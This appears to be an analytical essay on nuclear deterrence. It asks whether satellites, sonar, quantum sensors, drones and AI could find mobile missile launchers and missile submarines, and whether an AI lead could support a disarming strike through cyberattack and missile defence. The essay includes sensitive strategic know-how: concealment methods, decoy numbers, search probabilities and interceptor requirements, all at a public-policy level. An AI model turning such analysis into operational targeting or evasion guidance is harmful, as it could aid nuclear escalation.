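Radar satellites can watch a country whose airspace is closed to drones, and they work at night and through cloud, but following a truck from orbit is difficult. The Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007) explains that, from a satellite, the ground appears to move at about 15,000 miles per hour, and the radar has to pick out a vehicle moving only a few miles per hour faster. The office studied constellations of 5 to 21 satellites, costing from $25 billion to more than $90 billion over twenty years. The largest could usually produce an image of a chosen spot within 7 minutes, but all of them left gaps in coverage too long for tracking individual vehicles.

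Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, questioned whether the same American programme could persistently track China's DF-31 missiles, but warned that the huge American arsenal meant their survival was not guaranteed. Long and Green object that Li considered only radar satellites and left out intercepted signals, drones and sensors on the ground.

The fullest study of radar satellites is *Hide and Seek* (MacDonald 2021), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacDonald designed several constellations and repeatedly simulated how often each would detect a launcher. MacDonald combined this with a model of how the searcher's uncertainty about the launcher's position changes, then modelled a barrage of warheads over the remaining area, as in the table above but in far more detail. Tests against the forces of an equal and a weaker opponent showed that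 tracking would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found that cheap countermeasures, some already available, could defeat such a system, and concluded that radar satellites are unlikely to threaten mobile missiles enough to upset stability.

The cost estimate is the part most likely to be out of date. A few hundred billion dollars for 50 satellites is several billion each, which is close to what the Congressional Budget Office's figures imply. Satellites and launches have since become much cheaper. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) reports that launching a kilogram into low orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs about $1,500 on a Falcon Heavy rocket. Countries and companies put about 100 satellites a year into orbit in the 2000s and more than 2,800 in 2023. A French imaging satellite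 of the late 1980s cost $200 million, while a SkySat from the American company Planet costs under $5 million and takes much sharper pictures. Radar satellites will not get the full savings, because radar needs far more power than the cameras on SkySats.

Even the new camera satellites leave long gaps between passes. Planet's 21 SkySats pass over a given target six times a day on average, or once every four hours, and a launcher could drive 160 km in that time. The company plans up to 30 passes a day, which would cut the average gap to 48 minutes and the possible drive to 32 km. The cameras also need daylight and clear skies.

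The American military is working on continuous tracking but does not yet have a dedicated system for it. In 2023 the Air Force retired its E-8C JSTARS radar aircraft, which tracked ground vehicles (DefenseScoop, *Space Force, IC prep to launch more sats*). The first satellites designed to replace them should launch in 2028 (C4ISRNET, *Space Force preps infrastructure operators for target tracking mission*, 2025). America's spy satellite agency has launched more than 100 satellites into low orbit in recent years (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Space Force Zeroes in on Targeting from Orbit, but Timeline Unclear*). Some satellites due for launch before 2028 can help to track vehicles, but a Space Force spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2025) that they "were built primarily for other missions". A Russian or Chinese planner who counted satellites could easily conclude that continuous tracking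 had already begun. Secret systems may also be more capable than the public ones.

### Whether AI removes the obstacle

More sensors produce more images than people can examine, and AI is supposed to solve this problem. Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, makes the strongest version of this claim. During the Cold War, satellites passed over only occasionally, and the only way to destroy a moving target was to bombard a wide area. Bracken thinks no single sensor would be enough. He expects drones, hacked cameras, phone tracking and informers to detect the same target repeatedly, while AI directs the search, extracts the target's position from the data and sends it to fast missiles.

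In 2019, Loss was sceptical that software could find mobile missiles on land. Such software learns to recognise objects from examples, and there were few pictures of missile launchers but many of ordinary trucks. A program trained on those pictures can score well by hardly ever reporting a launcher. Adding artificial pictures of launchers might make it mistake trucks for launchers instead. An enemy could also corrupt the training data. Nobody could test the system fully without attacking a nuclear power.

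Kallenborn replied that human analysts would work alongside the AI. They could narrow the search using what they knew of the enemy's doctrine, habits and past positions, and could check whatever the software found. Swarms of drones with different sensors could rule out false alarms. He conceded that checking takes time. By the arithmetic above, if the delay grows from 5 minutes to 15, the area where a launcher could be grows from 35 to 314 square km.

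Some of this dispute has been settled, since sorting through huge numbers of satellite images is now a commercial service. FlightGlobal reported in 2026 that the Chinese company MizarVision, which owns no satellites, uses AI to scan images that others sell. Pimpale writes that even commercial radar satellites can now image moving vehicles the size of a truck, and that a constellation able to follow trucks across a whole country could be built today without any advantage in AI. In Pimpale's view, AI would mainly speed up manufacturing, combine images from different satellites and make some more exotic sensors practical. AI therefore has a smaller role in this argument, the most ambitious recent case for finding mobile launchers, than it had in the 2019 argument.

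Identification remains the weak point in that case. Pimpale reasons that the JSTARS aircraft could tell tanks from trucks, so its replacements in orbit almost certainly can too. But an aircraft is much closer to its target than a satellite and moves far more slowly, and telling a tank from a truck is easier than telling a missile launcher from a truck disguised as one. Examples are also still scarce. According to Bracken, no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, so software has no pictures of a real wartime dispersal to learn from.

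False alarms are a problem even for very good software because launchers are so rare. Suppose 50 are on the roads among 100,000 other heavy vehicles, and a program detects 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles. It will produce about 48 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. Even if it wrongly flags only one ordinary vehicle in a thousand, there will be about two false alarms for each correct one. Checking again from other angles would remove many of the false alarms, provided the mistakes were accidental.

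### Hiding, decoys and deception

Decoys are designed to be mistaken for launchers, so looking again may not correct the error. If each of 50 launchers has five convincing decoys, the attacker faces 300 targets and needs 900 warheads instead of the 150 in the favourable case above. Decoys cost money and need crews, and they have to drive, park and use the radio like real launchers. But they work even if the owner doesn't know how good the attacker's sensors are.

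Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Horowitz cites, argues that AI can aid deception as well as detection. Fetter and Sankaran also expect new technology to give missile owners more ways to fool an enemy. Software could, for example, plan the movements of decoys or invent plausible radio traffic. If deception improves along with detection, a country with far better sensors than those of 1991 might still be unsure which vehicles carry missiles.

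A mobile launcher's simplest defence is to stay under cover whenever a satellite passes and drive only in the gaps. Pimpale estimates that the gap between radar passes over a given region is now about 30 minutes, long enough for a launcher to travel 20 km. A 100 km route would need about six shelters. If more satellites cut the gap to 5 minutes, the same route would need 31 shelters, and with continuous coverage the method would fail.

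The owner could then cover the road with metal mesh fine enough to block radar, and lay opaque fabric on top to block cameras. Pimpale thinks a country could do this within months, probably on remote government land, because drivers on public roads would lose their phone and satellite navigation signals. An attacker might respond with lasers in orbit that detect exhaust fumes seeping through the mesh, though measuring one vehicle's fumes from that distance would take much better lasers and sensors than exist now. The owner could seal and ventilate the covered road or run the launchers on electricity. By this point it would have built something like the shelter networks that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and abandoned. Many launchers might survive an attack, but they would no longer be cheap and could travel only on covered roads.

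Drones and hidden ground sensors could watch places that satellites cannot. The RQ-170, a stealthy American drone that became public in 2009, flew over Iran and Pakistan undetected, though one crashed in Iran in 2011. Long and Green thought it could follow launchers in countries with weak air defences, and they suggested careful routes around the stronger defences of Russia and China. Pimpale is more doubtful, because covering the possible launch areas would take dozens of drones, most of them slow, and the target country would be alerted if it discovered one. Ground sensors disguised as rocks have a similar weakness, since a country that finds one will search the whole route for others.

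The remaining disagreement is largely about how well crews will do their job. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald argues that other scholars assume careless operation, and that simple changes in routine already make mobile missiles survivable. Pimpale thinks satellites could find nearly all the launchers of a country that had dispersed them but not yet built its defences, and so sees great value in an attacker developing its sensors secretly. A Cold War case gives some support to the worry about carelessness. The RAND analyst Andrew Marshall found in 1960 that Soviet bombers had no ground alert and took six to eight hours just to load, while most of his colleagues assumed Moscow had made the bombers' survival its priority. A mobile force whose crews rarely leave garrison, or chat on the radio when they do, could be in just as much danger while its government believes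 it is safe.

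## Judging whether new sensors can find missile submarines

A missile submarine on patrol has far more room to hide than a launcher on a road, and the water above it blocks radar and most light. However, *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick 2025), a study of American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines, assumes that satellites can see any boat in port or on the surface. An assessor should therefore count boats in port as fixed targets and ask how easily a rival could find those at sea.

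### How hunters find a submarine

Sound is the best way to detect a submarine because it travels much farther through water than light or radio waves do. Passive sonar picks up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the hunter. It shows only the direction of the noise, so the hunter has to manoeuvre to estimate the distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. But the submarine can detect the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can detect the echo, which gives it a chance to escape.

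In deep water, sound can carry for hundreds of miles. It slows down as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the layer where they travel slowest, called the deep sound channel, so noise in that layer stays trapped and fades very little.

Outside the channel, ranges are shorter and hard to predict. Chinese naval researchers, whose work Stefanick cites, estimated how far away American equipment could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, a 250 km gap between the East China Sea and the Philippine Sea. Missile submarines on patrol have good reason to move slowly, and against a slow submarine, a microphone array towed behind a ship would have a range of 1 to 6 km and a large seabed array 5 to 63 km. Against a fast submarine, the towed array would have a range of 3 to 49 km and the seabed array 50 to 90 km.

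Submarines are getting quieter while many seas are getting noisier. Noise in the Barents Sea, north of Russia, has been rising by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in sound power. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) adds that warming water is shortening acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas studied.

A steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and quantum magnetometers can measure very small distortions. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts the upper limit on their range in the near future at about 10 km. The maker of one current detector, already a quantum device, claims a range of 1,200 metres. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive reaches only 2.2 times as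 far, and extending the range from 1,200 metres to 10 km would require detecting a distortion nearly 600 times weaker.

Even that assumes the sensor can distinguish a submarine from everything else that disturbs the magnetic field. Coy cites airborne measurements in which about 0.01 nanotesla of noise remained after processing. With that much noise, the detection range in Coy's formula falls to less than 3 km. Navies can also reduce a hull's magnetism, and a submarine's heading affects the strength of its signal.

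Satellites would have to look for indirect signs. A submarine's turbulent wake can spread to the surface and change the pattern of waves enough for radar to detect, but the chance of seeing it drops sharply if the submarine is slow or deep, or if the wind is strong. Lidar, which fires laser pulses into the water and measures the reflected light, does not work through cloud, which covers 50 to nearly 80 percent of the Taiwan Strait on average. By Stefanick's estimate, a satellite would need about 2,000 powerful pulses a second to hit a submarine enough times as it passed overhead. Any other object 10 metres across would set off a false alarm.

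Hunters can avoid much of this difficulty by waiting outside a port or a narrow strait and following each submarine as it comes out.

### How long a search takes

If the hunter has no idea where the submarine is, the standard formula for a random search gives the chance of finding it:

*P* = 1 − exp(−*Wvt*/*A*)

*W* is the sweep width, which is twice the detection range because the hunter listens on both sides. *v* is the hunter's speed, *t* is the time spent searching and *A* is the area being searched, so *Wvt* is the area the hunter has swept. Sweeping an area equal to *A* gives only a 63 percent chance of finding the submarine, because a moving submarine can enter water the hunter has already checked. Reaching 95 percent takes three times as long, and reaching 99 percent takes more than four and a half times as long.

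The table uses Stefanick's figures for an attack submarine, a nuclear-powered boat that hunts ships and other submarines. It has a detection range of 10 km on either side, so it searches a path 20 km wide. It moves at 10 km/h to stay quiet and therefore covers 4,800 square km a day.

| Search | Chance after 1 day | Chance after 30 days | Time to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hunter in 1,000,000 sq km | 0.5% | 13% | 624 days |
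| 100 hunters in 1,000,000 sq km | 38% | almost certain | 6 days |
| 1 hunter in a protected area of 50,000 sq km | 9% | 94% | 31 days |
| 10 hunters in the same protected area | 62% | almost certain | 3 days |

A hundred hunters would be twice the size of the American attack submarine fleet, which had 50 boats in 2022. A million square km is a small part of the ocean open to American missile submarines, which Stefanick estimates at tens of millions of square km. In 20 million square km, the same hundred hunters would need about four months to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single boat.

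The submarine's calculated risk of being found is much higher in the protected area, but this is an overestimate. Shallow water usually shortens sonar ranges. With a detection range of 3 km instead of 10, one hunter's chance of finding the submarine within 30 days falls from 94 to 58 percent. The formula also leaves out false alarms, decoys and efforts to stop the search.

### From one detection to a tracked fleet

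The percentages in the table are chances of finding one submarine once, but a disarming strike requires the attacker to know where every boat is at the same moment. If a submarine moves at 10 km/h after being detected, a day later it could be anywhere in an area of about 180,000 square km. If an attacker could track each of ten boats 90 percent of the time, and losing one boat did not affect the chance of losing another, it would be tracking all ten at once only about 35 percent of the time.

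Stefanick works through an example in which ten American attack submarines search for a fleet of five missile submarines. The fleet patrols 3 million square km, roughly the area he assumes for either the Russian or the Chinese fleet. He favors the hunters by assuming they know which fifth of the area each boat is in. After 60 days, they have about a 10 percent chance of having found all five boats and a 28 percent chance of having found only one or two. After 180 days, the chance of having found all five reaches 77 percent. Even then, the hunters would have to keep following each boat they found while they looked for the others.

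False alarms make tracking even harder. Software has to classify faint signals as submarines or noise thousands or millions of times an hour. If it is too sensitive, it combines unrelated noises into the track of a submarine that does not exist. When false alarms become too dense, tracking programs lose the real target however much computing power they have.

The defender can also search for the hunter, which is more likely to be detected the longer it stays in waters full of the defender's sensors. If those sensors are three times as likely each day to detect the hunter as the hunter is to detect the missile submarine, the hunter has a 75 percent chance of being detected first. A missile submarine can also lead a possible pursuer past a known sensor, a practice that American intelligence analysts called "delousing".

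### What happened in the Cold War

The United States followed a large part of the Soviet missile submarine fleet for several years. Its Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS) was a network of seabed microphones that used the deep sound channel. Soviet submarines of the 1960s carried short-range missiles, so they had to leave the Arctic and cross the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten American cities. According to the Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part I*, satellites and radio intercepts showed that a submarine was leaving, SOSUS tracked it, and an attack submarine then tried to follow it. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* reports that trailing was so common that American submarines collided with the boats they were following at least three times in 1970 alone.

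Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep* recounts how USS *Batfish* trailed a Soviet Yankee-class missile submarine in 1978 through storms, fishing fleets and the noise of oil exploration. *Batfish* travelled 10,369 miles to follow the submarine for 8,871 miles, and the Soviet crew apparently never noticed. The extra distance is consistent with the manoeuvring that passive sonar requires. A pursuer cannot keep this up for long if it is no faster than its target or becomes noisy when it speeds up.

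Accounts differ on how complete the tracking was. *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015) reports that nearly every Yankee-class submarine within range of the United States was in the line of fire of a trailing submarine. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". But the Submarine Force Museum notes that Soviet missile submarines sometimes reached the Atlantic and Pacific undetected. Even a closely tracked submarine might have launched a few missiles, because some plans had the pursuer attack only when it heard missile tubes opening or the first missile launching.

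Soviet Yankee submarines left on patrol to a strict timetable. A Russian account quoted in the IUSS-CAESAR Alumni Association's *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS* gives this as one reason the Americans tracked them so well. The routine made the submarines easier to find than they had to be, given their design. Mobile launchers that rarely leave their garrisons have the same weakness.

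The advantage did not last. The Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III* dates a setback for submarine hunters to 1972, when the Soviet navy was introducing submarines whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. The navy could keep these submarines in "bastions", home waters that its ships, aircraft and attack submarines defended. Soviet submarines also became quieter. CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?* links that to John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who sold secrets to Moscow from 1968 to 1985. His spy ring revealed how easily the Americans could hear Soviet submarines.

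It is hard to say how safe the Soviet leadership thought its submarines were before then. The CIA judged in the early 1970s that the Soviet navy knew of American proposals to trail its boats and expected to meet Western submarines on the routes to the open sea. But the navy may not have known how often the trailing succeeded. Knowing about the practice apparently did not help the crew that *Batfish* followed in 1978 notice that it was being trailed, even though Walker had started spying years earlier. A government can know that a rival hunts its submarines without knowing whether a particular boat is being followed.

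### The "transparent oceans" debate

Some analysts think new technology could bring back that kind of exposure, this time for every fleet. The best-known forecast came from a team at the Australian National University in 2020. *Transparent Oceans?*, the team's full study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, rated the chance of transparent oceans by the 2050s as "likely" or higher in most circumstances, and as "very likely" on some views. Williams (2020), a member of the team, wrote in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* that nuclear deterrence at sea "only works if you can keep your submarine hidden."

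Bradbury and colleagues considered broad areas of future science rather than predicting that any particular device would succeed. They combined their judgments in Intelfuze, a program that intelligence analysts use to estimate probabilities from poor or speculative data. Even when they assumed generous progress in hiding submarines, the chance of detection fell only from "very likely" to "likely", so they suggest that the task of staying hidden "may be insuperable".

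The most thorough published reply is by Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, an article in the journal *International Security*. Sanchez, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, took the technologies that people in the debate mention most often and made rough calculations of what each could add. He looked at quantum sensors, space-based sensors, lidar, advanced acoustic sensors and AI. The abstract of an earlier talk on the study (Sanchez, in *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*) explains why most of them fail:

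- **Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors** do not address what limits detection today. Coy's calculation shows why for magnetometers: the trouble is mostly background noise and distance, and a more sensitive instrument picks up more noise as well.
- **Space-based sensors and lidar** would need technical advances far beyond anything that looks plausible in the foreseeable future.
- **AI applied to passive sonar** is the only one that helps. It can pick a submarine's sound out of the background better than older methods, but the results in the unclassified literature suggest gradual improvement.

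Sanchez concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. According to the Belfer Center's summary, this finding covers only "currently survivable" fleets, so it does not apply to a country whose submarines a rival can already follow.

Stefanick reaches a similar view of AI for different reasons, and expects it to help defenders at least as much as hunters. The most successful programs combine neural networks with knowledge of ocean physics, but they still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. They learn best from years of recordings by sensors that stay in one place, and a country can collect these recordings much more easily near its own coast than near a rival's.

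The two sides are partly answering different questions. Sanchez tests known technologies against known physics, which cannot rule out an effect nobody has discovered yet. Bradbury and colleagues allow for discoveries but name no mechanism, so readers cannot check their forecast. They also forecast only whether submarines can be detected, which falls far short of tracking every boat in a fleet. For the next twenty years, Sanchez's evidence is much stronger. The Australian forecast matters more to a government designing submarines that will still be at sea in the 2050s. Sanchez's finding on AI is the part of the study most likely to become outdated, because it depends on what researchers have published so far.

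Asia Times reports a bolder prediction by David Stupples, a British engineering professor, that systems which learn and anticipate submarine movements could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s. Chinese articles have put a submarine's chance of surviving against one such system at 5 percent. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London pointed out that the system would need several layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a great deal of data on how each target sounds. Even if the figure were right, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten submarines survived with all its missiles, assuming each one's chance was independent.

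### Underwater drones

Drones might make up for the shortage of submarine hunters. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that they could expose missile submarines and make governments less willing to cut their land- and air-based nuclear forces. The Naval Submarine League describes a Pentagon concept for a drone that would tether itself to a submarine and occasionally glide to the surface to report its position. It also describes *Sea Hunter*, an uncrewed surface ship built to follow submarines for 10,000 nautical miles at 12 knots, which would take about five weeks.

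Energy is the main obstacle for underwater drones. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study of a large drone with an improved power supply. The drone could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h, which would take about twelve and a half days. At 19 km/h it would run out of energy after 560 km, in about 30 hours. Missile submarines can reach 20 knots (37 km/h) and stay at sea for months. Diesel engines would give a drone more range but make it easy to hear. A small nuclear reactor would need so much quieting equipment that the drone would be nearly as large and expensive as an attack submarine.

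Drones could instead take turns trailing a submarine. But the submarine chooses the route, so a fresh drone would have to be within signalling distance wherever the old one stopped. Stefanick considers a signalling range of 10 km generous and thinks the signals would probably be too loud to stay secret. Even with that range, covering 10 million square km would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. Coy cites a similar estimate of a million floating magnetic detectors, each with a 10 km range. A million would cover nearly the whole world ocean. About 40,000 would be enough for 10 million square km, but no navy has close to that many either.

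Drones are more useful near the coast, where they can recharge and do not need to hide. A defender could use them to patrol for intruders, check the seabed for mines or imitate its own submarines. The Russian design bureau Rubin advertises a drone with a range of 1,400 km that can lay a false trail. An attacker could also use drones to lay mines outside a port, which worries Stefanick more than long-distance trailing.

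A government may fear drones before they work. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) say automation may make disarming strikes easier, but they think it more likely that other countries will merely believe it does.

### Open ocean and home waters

American missile submarines are the hardest to find. They are probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world, they can patrol most of two oceans, and they do not need an escort. Stefanick considers them essentially invulnerable at sea for the next twenty years and beyond. Very quiet submarines may not notice each other. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

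Russia and China cannot rely on distance in the same way. Their ports are close to American allies, and their submarines must pass through monitored straits to reach the open ocean. Russia's newest missile submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones. China's are harder to judge. In 2009, American naval intelligence rated them noisier than Russian attack submarines of the Cold War, but some Chinese sources say they are as quiet as the American Los Angeles class. A retired US Navy intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that they were too quiet for the navy to be confident of finding them once a crisis had begun. He concluded that the navy should follow every Chinese missile submarine from the start of its patrol.

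In Stefanick's account, the safety of both fleets therefore depends heavily on what the United States does early in a crisis. The search formula does not apply if US attack submarines are already trailing the missile submarines. Otherwise, the search could take months, and the attack submarines would also be in demand to protect aircraft carriers or to fight around Taiwan. The United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985, nearly twice as many as in 2022. Attack submarines that entered the bastions to fight ordinary warships could also sink a missile submarine by accident.

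The bastions are getting harder to enter. In 2017 Chinese state media announced a plan to spend about $300 million over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas, and Russia is building seabed listening systems in the Arctic. Clark and Walton, of the Hudson Institute, warn that such defences could stop American submarines from tracking Russian missile submarines. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) calls China's build-up arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War.

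However, even gradual progress in sonar could matter for a small, confined fleet. If AI increased the detection range by half in Stefanick's search for five submarines, the chance of finding all five within 60 days would rise from about 10 to 26 percent. Doubling the range would raise it to 45 percent. The same improvement would make almost no difference in 20 million square km of open ocean. So "evolutionary" progress could be harmless to the United States but a serious worry for China, especially if few of its boats are at sea.

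### Danger without any sign

Press points out that submarines can become vulnerable without any sign of it. A submarine that a rival has learned to follow still leaves port, completes its patrol and comes home, as the Soviet Yankee-class submarines did.

Some methods of detection are much easier to hide than others. A million floating sensors or a new fleet of radar satellites would be impossible to hide, and the submarines' owner would have years to develop decoys and jamming. But a quiet submarine waiting outside a port might go unnoticed, as might better software for microphones that have been on the seabed for decades. The one technology that Sanchez expects to help is thus among the easiest to introduce in secret.

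A country can learn more about how detectable its missile submarines are by trying to track them itself. In 1961, according to the Naval Submarine League, American seabed arrays tracked USS *George Washington*, the country's first missile submarine, across the Atlantic to Britain. A country without comparable sensors cannot run as demanding a test. Even if its own navy fails to find its submarines, a rival with better sensors might still do so.

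## Judging whether a lead in AI could add up to a disarming strike

An attacker that misses some of a rival's weapons could still prevent retaliation if the survivors never receive their orders, or if it shoots them down on the way. In an interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, published in 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examine three ways to take away a rival's second strike:

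1. find and destroy its whole arsenal, in what strategists call a "splendid first strike";
2. disable its nuclear command, control and communications, the networks that carry warnings to leaders and orders to weapons;
3. build missile defences that can stop whatever is left.

They think AI could help with all three, but probably not enough to end nuclear deterrence. Pimpale, whose work on mobile launchers came up earlier, thinks a large lead in AI might be enough to end it by the mid-2030s.

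### How the gains multiply

As with Wohlstetter's hurdles, a warhead's overall chance of reaching its target is the product of its chances of surviving the attack, receiving an order and getting past the defences. In the table's invented example, a country has 200 warheads on land, and the last two columns add an undetected submarine with 50 more.

| Attacker's progress | Survive | Receive orders | Get past defences | Arrive from land | Total with a submarine that needs orders | Total with a submarine that has standing orders |
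|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 90% | 90% | 65 | 105 | 110 |
| Each chance halved | 20% | 45% | 45% | 8 | 18 | 31 |
| Halved again | 10% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 1 | 4 | 12 |

Halving each of the three chances cuts retaliation from land by seven-eighths, even though no single step looks decisive. One hidden submarine restores much of the lost retaliation, especially if its captain can fire without a new order. Winter-Levy says one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, four times the 50 assumed here.

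The averages are misleading for a submarine that needs orders to fire, because all its warheads depend on the same message. In the bottom row, there is about a 78 percent chance that it never fires and a 22 percent chance that about 11 of its warheads arrive. The attacker would risk losing several cities if the message got through.

The steps also affect each other. If fewer missiles survive, the attacker can aim more interceptors at each one. But if the owner detects tampering with its command network, it may send its launchers and submarines out of their bases, and many more would survive.

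### Pimpale's case for a large AI lead

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things an attacker has to do at once: prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept the surviving missiles and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that none of this is physically impossible, so the main barrier has been cost.

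The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out a weapon the other side adds. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The attacker can then add missiles for less than the defence spends to stop them. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defence would have the cost advantage instead. These prices are hypothetical, and America's current long-range interceptors cost about $70 million each.

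Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, and supports this with the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, and another 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. Even if AI did all of that work for free, making and launching the products would still cost 31 to 51 percent of what the companies spend now. To cut total costs tenfold, they would also have to reduce these production costs by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale thinks much of that is possible, since production also involves many engineers and some parts are expensive mainly because of their design and testing. A star tracker, a sensor that measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of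 components.

Pimpale grants that AI is much less mature in most branches of engineering than in software, but expects its engineering abilities to follow the same trend. The evidence includes discoveries by OpenAI's models in mathematics and physics. But a proof doesn't require a factory or a test range, so this is weak evidence of how fast anyone could build a satellite network.

Pimpale's longer essay grants that experiments would eventually limit the pace of development, however capable the AI. If building and testing take up four years of a ten-year programme, it would still take four years even if AI made the design work instant. The essay nevertheless estimates that a country with a big enough lead could be ready to strike in two to five years. It considers only the United States and China capable of trying.

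The attack would be easiest without warning in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison and only a handful of submarines at sea. Pimpale's argument relies on satellite radar, lidar and underwater drones to find those submarines, but Stefanick and Sanchez found all three badly limited. Cheaper satellites would not make the wake of a slow, deep submarine any clearer. Finding the submarines is the weakest part of the case, and the table shows how much depends on it.

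### Disabling command and communications

The American command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. AI might help an attacker find mobile or airborne command posts. It would be less useful against bunkers 700 metres underground, which can survive a direct hit even if the attacker knows where they are.

Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to contribute to a disarming strike, and also the hardest to assess. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could take over a warning system outright, but expects AI that finds software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos model, to help confuse or delay it. A short delay could be enough for a strike to hit missiles before they leave their silos. It would do little against a submarine at sea, which can wait hours or days before retaliating.

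A cyberattack in support of a disarming strike has to begin long before the attacker launches its missiles, because it requires lasting access to the defender's network. A defender that discovers the intrusion may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. The attacker also can't test its software on the real target, so it has to use a copy built from whatever it knows about a very secret system. The defender can also use AI to find and repair the flaws the attack relies on.

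Cutting off a country's leaders may not stop retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Russia's Perimeter system is also meant to allow retaliation if the leadership is dead. Pimpale describes it as passing launch authority to people in a bunker, who would then decide whether to launch.

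### What missile defence can stop

Pimpale says missile defence makes the whole scheme viable, because even a very good first strike would miss some weapons. The best public evidence on missile defence is the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022), which a group of physicists revised in February 2025. They studied whether the United States could stop one North Korean intercontinental missile, or ten fired together. They left out Russia and China, whose forces are larger and more advanced.

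The only system now defending the continental United States against such missiles has 44 interceptors, in Alaska and California. They are meant to hit warheads in space and have done so in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. The plan is to fire four or five at each target. If each shot had an independent 55 percent chance, four shots would stop a warhead 96 percent of the time. Firing four at each of ten warheads would use up 40 interceptors, and at least one warhead would still get through about a third of the time.

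In practice, interceptor shots are not independent. If all the interceptors share a design flaw or home in on the same decoy, firing more of them does not help. A light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead in space because there is no air to slow it, and the attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon. As of 2021, no test had included complex countermeasures. The attacker could also detonate a nuclear weapon at high altitude to blind the radars. The American Physical Society expects the system's capabilities to remain low for the next 15 years.

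A defence could avoid many of the decoys by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning, but that leaves only about three to five minutes. Interceptors on ships or drones near North Korea could reach some liquid-fuel missiles in time, but they would often be too slow to catch solid-fuel ones. Interceptors in orbit would not depend on finding a base nearby, but most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. The physicists estimate how many it would take:

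| North Korean attack | Interceptors if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors if people have 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 4 liquid-fuel missiles | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 liquid-fuel missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 10 solid-fuel missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 |

A defense needs far more interceptors against solid-fuel missiles because they burn out after about 170 seconds instead of 289. The estimates assume that every interceptor works and that the system doesn't try to protect Alaska or northern cities.

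Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. At the ratios in the table, they could engage about 62 solid-fuel missiles fired together from one area, or 28 if people had half a minute to decide. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a very successful first strike, but not a large force launched on warning.

Cost is also a problem. Using older price estimates, the physicists calculated that if an attacker added one missile for $20 million, the defence would have to spend about 1,000 times as much. Cheaper commercial launches and satellites might cut the defence's costs tenfold or more. If AI then cut them another tenfold, the defence would still pay about ten times as much as the attacker, whereas Pimpale's argument requires it to pay less. The physicists also expect a system like this to take a decade or more to design and build, and about as long again to expand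 significantly. A rival would see it being built and could shoot at the first satellites before there were enough for the system to work.

### Whether an attacker would trust the plan

If an attacker is 90 percent sure of meeting each of Pimpale's six requirements, and the risks are independent, it has a 53 percent chance of meeting them all. To be 95 percent sure of the whole plan, it would need to be more than 99 percent sure of each part. Missile defence lowers these thresholds somewhat by making up for a few misses, but the attacker cannot rehearse the complete attack to find out how sure it should be. Lalwani asks whether a president who heard that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons would simply believe it.

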